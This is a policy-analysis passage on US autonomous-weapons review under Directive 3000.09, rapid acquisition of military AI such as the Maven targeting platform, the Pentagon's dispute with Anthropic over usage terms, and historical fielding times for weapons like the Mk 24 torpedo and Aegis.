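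Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande would extend the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to software that can assign targets and decide when to strike without further human intervention. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), they argue that such software can "select and engage" just as a drone can. This makes sense, since the danger does not depend on whether the computer is inside the drone. But their definition would still leave out a program that only makes recommendations, even if officers almost always accepted them. Covering that program would require a rule about how carefully people check its advice.

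### What is known about actual reviews

The Pentagon has not published how many weapons it has reviewed, approved, refused or exempted by waiver, or how long any review took. The directive sets no deadline for a decision.

The clearest statement about senior reviews came in March 2019, when a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one. Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to get a weapon approved through such a review. Officials became less open after the 2023 revision. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a senior Pentagon expert said that August, "We have started that process," but would not give details because they were classified. A spokesperson then refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior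 officials had not publicly confirmed whether the US was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

This record gives little support to the claim that the directive slows adoption. If no weapon needed senior review between November 2012 and March 2019, such reviews delayed nothing in that period. The directive could have caused delay then only by discouraging developers from proposing autonomous weapons, or by leading them to redesign weapons to qualify for an exemption. Reviews may have caused delays since, but nobody outside the department can measure them.

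Several other explanations fit the absence of applicants as well as a rigorous review does, though Allen treats that absence as perhaps the strongest proof of rigor. Developers may have thought the policy banned such weapons, the misunderstanding Allen's article sets out to correct. They may also have had nothing ready to submit; Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that even the most advanced autonomous weapons programs were still experimental. A company might also keep an operator in charge because customers prefer it or because the software is not good enough.

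The lack of a public record equally weakens the case that the directive makes weapons safer. Senior officials may have secretly rejected weapons or sent them back for repairs, or developers may have fixed faults in order to pass review, but no public evidence shows that either happened.

### Whether the directive helps or deters developers

Some experts think the 2023 revision made approval easier to get. The arms control analyst Michael Klare told Breaking Defense that it gave commanders and project managers "a green light" by showing them which criteria they had to meet. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive and analyzed the revision in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), told Breaking Defense that the old version required a review without explaining how to start one. The revision added a flow chart and a working group of officials who can advise a service on whether its weapon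 needs senior review and what problems might come up.

Allen and Horowitz worry that developers misunderstand the directive. Allen quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, as saying in 2021 that Pentagon policy required a human to authorize an engagement at some point. Policy did not require this, and Allen notes that the directive expressly exempted some of the applications Pelini thought it forbade. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, also said that policy required a human decision in lethal attacks on people. Horowitz was still trying to correct these beliefs in 2025, two years after the directive was revised.

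The quotations show that senior officers misread the policy, but none mentions a weapon that was delayed or abandoned as a result. Murray also described the requirement as "where I draw the line", so he might have objected to such weapons under any policy. If misunderstanding has held some weapons back, that safeguard would end once someone explained the rules. It would also discourage the wrong projects, since a gun that shoots down drones over a base is among the less worrying autonomous weapons.

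Allen and Horowitz differ widely on how hard senior review is. Allen, writing about the 2012 version, called it "incredibly rigorous." Horowitz calls the present review a simple checklist based on rules that weapons already had to follow, and thinks it places no undue burden on a military service. If Horowitz is right, the review should delay a sound weapon very little, but it also adds little screening beyond the existing tests and legal reviews. Its main benefit would be a second look by senior officials, which Horowitz thinks could make troops more willing to trust the weapons.

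Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argued in a 2023 analysis that the directive is too permissive. Human Rights Watch wants to ban weapons that select and attack targets without "meaningful human control", as well as all autonomous weapons that target people. The directive allows both if senior officials approve, and they can skip the review in an emergency. Human Rights Watch also objects that the Pentagon does not explain who decides what level of human judgment is appropriate or disclose how it uses the review.

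Human Rights Watch is less convincing when it argues that the 2023 directive weakened the standard for testing and training. Under the 2012 text, these would "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, while under the 2023 text they would provide only "sufficient confidence." The new wording is more accurate because no number of tests can guarantee that a weapon will never fail. Still, the Pentagon would do more for safety by stating how much confidence is sufficient. Human Rights Watch's complaint about secrecy is stronger, because without a record of decisions outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply the criteria strictly.

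These criticisms can all be correct at once. One developer may avoid autonomous weapons because it believes in a rule that does not exist, while another that understands the directive may get a dangerous weapon through its review.

### Reports to Congress and the Senate committee's proposals

Congress has demanded some of the missing information. The fiscal 2025 defense authorization act requires the Pentagon to report annually through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that, under the bill, each report must list the weapons that officials have approved or refused, those still under review, and any that have received waivers. The fiscal 2026 act requires a separate notice to Congress of each waiver. According to the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description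 of the weapon and the waiver's expected length. The act also adds legal reviews to the annual report.

The reports and notices must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The annual reports go to the congressional defense committees, so the public may not see them even though they are unclassified. Even a complete list of reviewed weapons would leave out any that developers were discouraged from proposing, so it would not capture the resulting delay.

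On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act that would write the current review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon can now change the process on its own by rewriting the directive, but if the process became law, it would need Congress to change that law.

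The committee also wants to define human judgment more precisely. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control if something failed. They would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. These rules could be stricter than the directive. For example, Horowitz's missile, which nobody can call back after launch, might not meet the requirement that operators be able to intervene, depending on how the final law treats weapons without a radio link.

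Another provision would create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This could improve screening more than an extra approval would, because officials reviewing a new weapon could learn from problems with earlier ones. The draft also makes DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, responsible for ensuring that these systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

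The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. Its text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a Senate bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed whose full title also refers to maximizing autonomy. The House committee's version was sparer. The Arms Control Association wrote in its July/August issue that the proposals' path through Congress was uncertain.

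A separate U.S. House bill, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (July 2026), would require the Pentagon to report how far its new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. This would measure delay in combat, but not the time that reviews add before fielding.

### The update due in September 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by September 3 and review it every year afterward. The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), did not specify any changes to the definitions, exemptions or approvals. It called for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and required the update to fit a broader policy of removing unnecessary barriers to deployment while keeping AI reliable and controllable. Officials could cite that policy either to shorten the review or to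 make it stricter.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former marine, objected to the speed. In a letter to Hegseth dated June 12, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on US troops, allies or civilians. He argued that enemies might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would expel US forces or close its airspace to them. This is a military reason for caution, even for someone who cares only about winning. Gallego asked for answers by June 26 to questions including whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and what would protect troops from mistaken recommendations by targeting software.

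By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued the update, so the 2023 version remained the latest one publicly known. The Pentagon could have changed the directive without announcing it, because a 2023 law requires it to notify the defense committees of a change within 30 days, but not the public. Vincent reports that the planned Autonomous Warfare Command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned forces. The command will have to follow whichever version of the directive is in force at the time.

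## Faster routes that bring AI into use

The Pentagon has several legal ways to buy things without the full sequence of requirements, budget lines, milestones and operational tests. Some are complete acquisition pathways and others are types of contract, so one project can combine them. For example, a company might build a prototype under a flexible contract as part of a fast-tracked program.

### Five ways around the ordinary process

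A commander whose troops face a threat they cannot counter can submit an urgent operational need. The Pentagon then aims to field a solution within two years, and usually pays for it by moving money from other purposes. These projects skip most of the requirements paperwork and the usual milestones. Testers still assess the equipment and report its faults, but the 2002 law behind the fastest version of this route bars any rule that would make a fault the deciding factor in whether to deploy it. Someone else decides whether troops are better off with the equipment than without it. That judgment is reasonable for a radio jammer when soldiers are dying for lack of one, but it offers less protection with targeting software, because many of the people hurt by the software's mistakes would be civilians. Urgent projects can also be slow, as the Navy's Fire Scout helicopter was.

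Other transaction agreements, the flexible contracts that the Defense Innovation Unit uses for prototypes, can also speed up the move to production. If companies competed for the prototype agreement and the prototype succeeds, officials can give the winner a production agreement without holding another competition. This shortens contracting but does not by itself remove any test.

The middle tier of acquisition replaces the ordinary milestones with a five-year limit. Under the software pathway, which goes further, a program office writes a short statement of what users need and must deliver software they can use in operations within a year of first spending development money. Users then judge at least once a year whether the releases are worth the cost.

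Subscribing to software that a company already sells is simpler still. There is no development program, so there are no milestones to pass, and a command can often pay from its operating budget.

| Route | Main steps it skips | Main steps that remain | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent operational need | Full requirements process, milestones, wait for a new budget line | A short assessment, safety checks | Projects below $525 million in development or about $3.1 billion in procurement, in 2020 dollars |
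| Other transaction agreement | Most procurement rules, sometimes a second competition | Whatever tests the program requires | $16 billion for prototypes in fiscal 2024 |
| Middle tier | Joint requirements review, ordinary milestones | Service approval, a test plan | Roughly 110 efforts in February 2026 |
| Software pathway | Joint requirements review, ordinary milestones | User reviews, testing, cybersecurity checks | More than 80 programs in early 2025 |
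| Commercial subscription | Development program and its milestones | Network authorization, the supplier's terms of use | More than $1 billion for the Maven contract's ceiling alone |

The most important safeguard that the faster routes can skip is independent operational testing. The law requires it for large programs, but many middle-tier efforts and most subscriptions can avoid it. Most of the other skipped steps, such as the wait for a budget line, were not designed to find dangerous AI. Software still needs authorization to run on a military network, and weapons still need the reviews in Directive 3000.09 whichever route the Pentagon uses to buy them.

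### Maven from 2017 to the war with Iran

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. In Iraq and Afghanistan, its drones had recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

The Maven Smart System, which grew out of this project, puts intelligence from many sources on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone pictures, and a person checks the label. The software then ranks the aircraft or weapons that could attack the target, using measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the strike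 and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff previously had to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

Between 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps tried Palantir's platform in a series of exercises. About 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is impressive, but an exercise is easier than a war, and the published comparison covers output but not how often either team was wrong. Some of the credit also belongs to a separate imagery tool from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which the corps used alongside the platform, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported.

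The Maven platform spread through licenses. From 2022, the Pentagon's central AI office paid for them while the NGA produced the computer-vision models. A five-year contract in May 2024 gave thousands of users at five combatant commands access to the platform (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). That November, Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's language model Claude to classified networks. Claude became the model behind Maven's written-language tools, which let analysts query the platform in ordinary English and look for patterns in thousands of detections.

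Maven had more than 20,000 reported users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had more than 100,000, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). James Mazol, a senior research official, linked the latest increase to the war with Iran, which began on February 28. But the number of users had already grown about 2.5-fold in the eight months before January, and it roughly doubled in the eight months after. The war may have sustained this growth, but these figures don't show that the war accelerated it.

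On March 9, nine days after the war began, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by September 30, the end of the fiscal year. The department's fiscal 2027 budget request included $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management platform. The Marine Corps expanded its own licenses on October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

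Maven therefore reached units, spread across the commands and was used in a war before it became a program of record, a budget status that most prototypes struggle to get. It took about nine years from its founding to get that status, but this delay is a poor measure of when officers began relying on it. Program-of-record status may even bring more scrutiny than the platform had before, since it gives auditors and Congress a defined program to examine.

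### From 100 targets a day to 5,000

Steckler's figures for Maven, which rise from under 100 targets a day to 1,000 and then 5,000, come from an unnamed NGA official whom the journalist Katrina Manson quotes in her book *Project Maven*. According to CSIS, the same source described a tenfold gain in speed followed by a fivefold one.

These numbers describe how many targets the system and its staff can process, not how many US forces struck. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day, or about 7 percent of what the official said the system and its staff could process. The remaining capacity may have gone to targets that commanders rejected or saved for later, or unused. The supply of aircraft, missiles and crews limits the number of strikes, however fast the software runs.

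The official's numbers also don't measure accuracy. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the evidence it gives is about speed and staffing. When Maven became central to a major air campaign, it had no published error rate, and the only estimate of its speed was anonymous.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile destroyed a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said more than 150 people were killed, many of them children. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound and had once been part of it. According to news reports in March 2026, a preliminary US military inquiry found American forces responsible and attributed the strike to outdated target data.

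Those accounts did not establish that AI chose, ranked or recommended the school. US forces were using Maven at the time, so the target may have passed through it, but that would not mean the software caused the mistake. Officers working from paper files with the same old data could have made the same mistake, and planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets well before the war.

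The strike points to a fault that ordinary AI testing would miss. Testers can measure whether a model tells a truck from a bus, but a perfect score would not reveal that a building in a target database had become a school. A platform that combines 179 sources takes on the errors in all of them. It could help by automatically comparing old records with recent images, or make matters worse by moving a bad record to a strike before anyone rechecked it. The outcome depends on how a headquarters uses the time the software saves.

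### Command centers, chatbots and a cheap drone

Maven is now central to a wider effort called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which connects sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. Plumb and Horowitz cite this wider effort as a success because it had a first working version in 18 months, which they credit to a process in which military users worked directly with engineers and senior leaders. However, they count the 18 months from a time when the program was already facing widespread criticism, and the Pentagon had been pursuing the idea since 2019. According to CSIS, GAO found in April 2025 that the department still had no framework to guide the effort and had not specified concrete goals or tracked progress toward them. The Pentagon therefore could not say how far the first version had advanced the effort.

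The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI companies, worth up to $200 million each, show how quickly the military can acquire general-purpose AI. OpenAI's was a prototype other transaction agreement. In August 2025, Plumb and Horowitz complained that the Pentagon was stuck in "experimentation mode" with these new contracts. Four months later, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial chatbots, beginning with Google's Gemini. Most staff use such tools for office work like summarizing documents and drafting memos, which is among the safer uses of military AI. The fast routes therefore seem to favor any software that companies already sell, rather than risky software in particular.

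The LUCAS drone is the strongest evidence that weapons can also reach use quickly. SpektreWorks, a small Arizona company, modeled this one-way attack drone on Iran's Shahed. The Pentagon displayed it in July 2025, and US forces had a squadron in the Middle East by December. They used it against Iran on February 28, 2026, less than a year after its contract. It costs about $35,000, roughly a third as much as the Switchblade drones that dominated Replicator.

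The Pentagon bought LUCAS quickly, but it could not have saved as much time on a drone that had to recognize its own targets through smoke and jamming. LUCAS's designers copied a proven type of weapon, and the drone can do its job by flying to coordinates that a person has chosen. Used that way, it is semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09 and needs no senior review.

### Three orders for speed

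Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 describes AI adoption as a race in which "speed wins". As Sullivan points out, it puts pressure on individual units by directing officials to review the funding of any exercise that does not make meaningful use of AI and autonomy. A commander who thinks a tool is not ready now has a financial reason to use it anyway. The strategy also includes classified annexes on special initiatives, which outsiders cannot assess.

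Hegseth told the central AI office to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. At ten live trials a day, 30 days is just long enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 percent, if no trial fails. Trials on stored data would go much faster. Thirty days is ample for testing a chatbot that drafts memos but short for testing a model that helps choose targets, especially if the testers also need to see how officers respond to its mistakes.

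The strategy's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive statutes, so Congress's rule on operational testing for major programs still applies, but the Responsible AI tenets are not protected by statute.

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and gave them 120 days to change their purchasing procedures to allow this. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for testing before and during use. Robustness includes working outside the conditions a system was built for, and failures there are the ones laboratory tests most often miss. Agencies had to draft standard testing methods within the same 120 days, by October 3, and plan a test range for national security AI if Congress provides the money.

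*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements, but warns that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. Horowitz sees more continuity than change from the Biden-era memorandum it replaced, and doubts whether people will trust this administration to carry out its promises. The privacy group EPIC is harsher, writing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the document pays "lip service" to rights and privacy. Nguyen's warning is the most useful for judging the memorandum's effect on weapons and targeting, because the deadlines for buying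 quickly and for working out how to test fell on the same day, and building a test range takes longer than signing a license.

The third order, an instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software" in force since September 8, 2026, encourages Pentagon teams to use AI to help write software. It keeps more specific duties than either of the other two orders. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), a person must approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security, and AI-written code must undergo the same kinds of review and security testing as handwritten code. Teams must also record which models and versions they used.

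The instruction also applies to AI capabilities in use. Each part of the department must identify the risks of a particular use, check performance against benchmarks before deployment and keep monitoring performance afterward. This addresses the gap in monitoring that GAO found in its audit of AI projects. The main weakness is that the organization that wants the software also decides which benchmarks are good enough.

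### Anthropic's terms of use

A military that subscribes to commercial software also has to deal with the seller's terms. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later court opinion.

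Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and on March 6 the Pentagon ordered the company's products removed within 180 days. Anthropic's lawyer told the court that the Pentagon should instead have let the contract end and bought from someone else (Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Sullivan notes that US forces reportedly used Claude to begin operations in Iran less than 24 hours after the Pentagon announced the supply chain risk label.

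Each side has a safety argument. Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon says that a restricted model might fail during an operation, and that the government should decide what its forces may lawfully do. A military can reasonably worry about a supplier that can switch off or alter a tool its troops depend on. NSPM-11 is meant to remove that danger by requiring that no company be able to disable or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. It does not settle who should set limits on lawful but dangerous uses, which Nguyen would leave to Congress.

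Courts have split over Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under another law as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported no ruling on the request as of the next day.

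The Pentagon needed months to replace Claude because few other models could run on its classified networks. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not just turn on a few others. Slow network authorization had thus given one supplier more influence than an open market would have. The 180 days ran out on September 2, and on September 11 officials were still aiming to finish moving classified work by October (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact, though he had a commercial interest in saying so (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Even if the changeover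 was smooth, it would take new tests to show whether the new models make as few mistakes.

Anthropic's terms restricted risky AI only narrowly and briefly. Neither restriction covered software that recommends targets to a person, so the terms did not prevent Claude's use in the air campaign. They also lasted only until the Pentagon found other suppliers. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to provide AI on classified networks. NSPM-11 makes it riskier for any of them to refuse a use, because agencies must now end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. A supplier can still say it thinks its model is unfit for a task, but it could now lose much more than one sale.

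### Why targeting software can overtake armed drones

Suppose a company offers the Pentagon two products: a drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself, and an update to targeting software that recommends tanks as targets to an officer. The drone needs a factory, non-Chinese batteries, live trials, trained crews and two rounds of senior review. The update needs permission to run on the network and whatever tests its program office chooses. The update could reach tens of thousands of users while the drone was still waiting for its first operational test.

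This difference is not always sensible, because the drone is not always more dangerous. It is harder to correct once launched, and an officer may catch a mistake by the software. But a faulty drone attacks one wrong target at a time, whereas a fault in shared software can affect recommendations at every headquarters that uses it. The Pentagon's rules depend mainly on whether a person makes the final choice and give little weight to how many choices that person has to make.

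Steckler also expects software to spread more easily than drones, though institutional habits and technical limits will slow both. In September 2026 Stanley said the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply chains, logistics and purchasing data, which suggests that some of the most dangerous uses have advanced furthest. This is probably because a targeting cell has one urgent job and a commander who wants the tool, while logistics data belongs to many offices and companies.

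Hardware may still slow the adoption of AI software. Mazol told the same conference that computing power was one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges, because it cannot use commercial data centers to train models on classified data. The department wants to build its own secure data centers under a program called AI Arsenal, and had asked Congress to fund them. Maven spread through licenses that a command could buy in months, but the Pentagon will have to fund the computers for its successors through the budget process.

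## How long earlier autonomous weapons took to reach service

Maven could spread through software licenses, but earlier autonomous weapons had to be manufactured, and many took more than a decade to reach service. The fastest reached combat in 17 months. Purchasing procedures explain some of the difference, but so do wars, immature technology, funding disputes and the attitudes of the people who had to use the weapons.

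### Dates for eleven systems

The table counts from when a military asked for a system or began serious work on it to when units first had it. The torpedo dates come from the Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, a history of Second World War homing torpedoes. Flanagan and Sweet's *AEGIS* and Hone, Smith and Easton's *The Politics of Developing the Aegis Combat System, Pt. 1* cover the Navy's Aegis system, which tracks many aircraft and missiles at once and directs a ship's missiles against them. RTX's *Patriot missile defense system* (2025) gives the manufacturer's chronology of Patriot, which the Army uses against aircraft and ballistic missiles. The Phalanx gun's dates come from the U.S. Navy and NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons.

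| System | Work began | First in service | Time taken | Did a war drive it? | Who pushed or resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German homing torpedoes | Mid-1930s | 1943 | About 8 years | Yes, eventually | Expecting a short war, Germany gave them low priority from 1939 to 1942 |
| US Mk 24 homing torpedo | December 1941 | May 1943 | 17 months | Yes | The Navy asked for it, and university and company scientists developed it |
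| US Mk 32 homing torpedo | 1942 | 1950 | 8 years | Until 1945 | The Navy canceled it when the war ended, then revived it |
| Typhon ship defense | 1959 | Never | Canceled by 1963 | No | The Defense Secretary canceled it because its radars were bulky and unreliable |
| Aegis ship defense | 1963 | 1983 | 20 years | No | Its project office pushed; others fought over its cost and its ship |
| Patriot | 1965 | 1982 | 17 years | No | The Army wanted a new long-range air defense |
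| Phalanx gun | 1973 or earlier | 1980 | At least 7 years | No | Navies worried about missiles after one sank an Israeli destroyer in 1967 |
| Automatic ground-collision avoidance | Mid-1980s | 2014 | Nearly 30 years | No | Engineers and safety officials pushed; many pilots were wary |
| THAAD missile defense | 1992 | 2008 | 16 years | No | Years of failed tests held it back |
| Predator drone | 1994 | 1995 | About 18 months | Yes, in Bosnia | Commanders and intelligence agencies wanted long surveillance flights |
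| X-47B carrier drone | 2007 | Never | Flew as a demonstrator | No | The Navy chose an unmanned tanker instead of a strike drone |

Two of these systems are not autonomous weapons. A crew on the ground flew the Predator, and the collision-avoidance system takes control of a fighter to save its pilot. They are useful here because they show how military pilots responded to machines that took over part of their work.

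Eleven well-documented systems are too few for a reliable average, and the result for each one depends on the starting date. Aegis took 26 years counting from 1957, when engineers at Johns Hopkins University began the work that led to it, 20 years from the Navy's formal request in 1963, and 14 years from 1969, when RCA won the main contract. Patriot took 17 years from the Army's first search for a new air defense, but only about six from the start of full-scale development in 1976. GAO counts from the formal program start to get its current average of 11 years for major programs, so the table does not show that the Pentagon used to be slower.

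Canceled projects are hard to count because many leave little public record. The United States worked on many homing torpedo designs during the war, but only three saw service before it ended. A list of weapons that reached units leaves out most of these failures, making development look more successful than it was.

Hardware may also be a poor guide to software. The closest precedent for software is the Army's attempt to digitize its forces in the 1990s. *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare* (Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo, 2023) says that the Army's leadership struggled to redesign units while also sending troops to Africa, the Middle East and the Balkans, and that the change took another generation. Commands can now subscribe to a finished targeting platform, which the Army could not do in the 1990s. But the Army already had computers then, and it was still slow to reorganize around them.

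### A homing torpedo in 17 months

In late 1941 German submarines were sinking Allied ships, and aircraft still lacked an effective way to attack the submarines. The US Navy asked civilian scientists whether they could build a small torpedo that an aircraft could drop near a submerged submarine and that would steer toward the submarine's noise. The scientists met at Harvard on December 10, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and within two weeks had outlined the requirements. The torpedo had to fit an existing bomb rack, run at 12 knots for at least five minutes and carry about 100 pounds of explosive.

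The Mk 24 torpedo, nicknamed Fido, had four underwater microphones around its middle. Its body blocked sound from the far side, so a submarine on the right produced a stronger signal in the right-hand microphone. A circuit compared the left and right signals and turned the rudder toward the stronger one. A second circuit did the same for up and down. Once an aircraft had dropped the torpedo, nobody could correct its course.

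Teams at Harvard and Bell Telephone Laboratories built competing versions of the torpedo and shared what they learned, which by one estimate saved a year. The Navy also paid a third company for a backup design it never needed. Bell alone made 192 test runs in the water between April 16 and October 20, 1942, about one a day, and Harvard made a comparable number. The engineers then froze the design, and a bathtub manufacturer helped make the shells. An American aircraft sank a submarine with the torpedo on May 14, 1943.

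The developers therefore saved time without giving up testing. They also tried to keep the torpedo from chasing friendly ships. If it rose above a depth of about 40 feet, a depth control overrode the homing system and took it back down. Allied aircraft did not drop it when working with surface ships. These measures were imperfect, and one Mk 24 chased the British carrier HMS Biter. A second article from the Naval Submarine League describes an early prototype that went after a distant fishing boat and disappeared.

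The Navy's ordinary torpedo, the Mk 14, had much worse trouble in the same years. It ran too deep and often failed to explode. When submariners complained, the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for torpedoes, replied that its calibration was correct and the submariners were using the weapon wrongly. Scientists found that the bureau had calibrated the depth gauge in still water, although the flow of water past a moving torpedo changes the pressure. The bureau had also tested the torpedo with a warhead lighter than the real one. A rushed project outside the bureau tested its weapon better than this established office with its own test procedures.

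The World War II Database, an amateur history site, says that officials called the Mk 24 a "mine" partly to avoid the bureau's slow approval process. The League's article gives secrecy as the reason. Sources also disagree about how many submarines the torpedo sank, but it was a success on any of their figures. One League article credits it with sinking 37 submarines and the other with 68, in 346 attacks. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Navy’s Use of Torpedoes* credits it with about 15 percent of the enemy submarines sunk from 1943 to the end of the war.

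Wartime programs were not always this fast. Germany lost a head start of several years on homing torpedoes because its leaders expected to win the war before the weapons were ready. The U.S. Navy's Fire Scout helicopter was also slow to reach service, despite an urgent request.

Wartime urgency could disappear quickly, as it did for the Mk 32 torpedo. The Mk 32 used the body of the Mk 24 but sent out its own sound pulses and steered by the echoes, so it could find a quiet submarine. This was harder because engineers had to fit a vacuum-tube sonar into less than two cubic feet. The torpedo worked against target submarines in July 1944, but the Navy canceled it at the end of the war after testing ten pre-production torpedoes. The fleet did not receive a revised version until 1950.

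### Twenty years for Aegis

In peacetime, the Navy spent much longer on a defense against Soviet missiles. Its first attempt, Typhon, failed because early-1960s technology could not produce the radar it needed. In 1965 a group of officers and engineers settled on a new design. Sixteen years later, in 1981, the Navy was installing a system with substantially the same architecture in its first Aegis ship.

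Part of that time went into engineering, including developing a radar that could switch between targets almost instantly without moving its antenna. Other delays had little to do with whether the system worked. After accepting the 1965 design, the Navy postponed development while it and the Army studied whether one system could serve both Aegis and the program that became Patriot. They decided that a fully shared system was impractical, and the Pentagon authorized the Navy's program in 1967.

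By 1971 critics inside the Navy were objecting that the program took up too much of the engineering budget. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the Navy's top officer, asked for a cheaper version and considered canceling the project. He approved production plans in November 1972, after tests of the Navy's own Harpoon missile had shown how dangerous such missiles were becoming.

The next dispute was over whether the ships carrying Aegis should be nuclear-powered. Congress passed a law in 1974 requiring nuclear power for major warships, but the Defense Secretary's office thought nuclear ships cost too much to buy in useful numbers. In January 1975 the office decided to request no money for Aegis ships. President Ford helped break the deadlock later that year by promising a written justification for a conventionally powered ship, and the Navy put Aegis on an existing destroyer design.

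Congress also insisted that Aegis succeed in tests at sea, with sailors maintaining it. The Navy converted a test ship in just over three months in the summer of 1974, and the system hit a variety of targets in January 1975. The months of sea trials gave useful evidence about whether the system worked, whereas the quarrel over propulsion nearly ended the program without producing any evidence about the system's reliability.

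### A safety system that waited nearly thirty years

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they black out in a hard turn or concentrate on a target for too long. Automatic ground-collision avoidance compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb, then returns control to the pilot.

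Engineers began testing early versions of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on a modified F-16 in the mid-1980s. The Air Force put the system on operational F-16s in 2014, and it has since saved more than ten pilots. Earlier fielding could have saved pilots who died in preventable crashes during the intervening years.

Some of the wait was useful. An automatic climb at the wrong moment could ruin an attack or cause a collision, so pilots had good reason to distrust a system that reacted too early. The designers put avoiding harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing a ground collision third. They also needed better terrain maps and digital flight-control computers, which many older F-16s lacked.

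But funding and attitudes also delayed the system. It competed for money with weapons and sensors that helped pilots fight, and pilots, who prized control of the aircraft, had to let a computer overrule them. It gained a stronger sponsor in the 2000s, when the Pentagon set out to reduce accidents. The system took longer to reach service than any weapon in the table, even though it needed no permission under Directive 3000.09, since it is not a weapon, and its main purpose was to save the service's own pilots.

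### Apaches and Shadows

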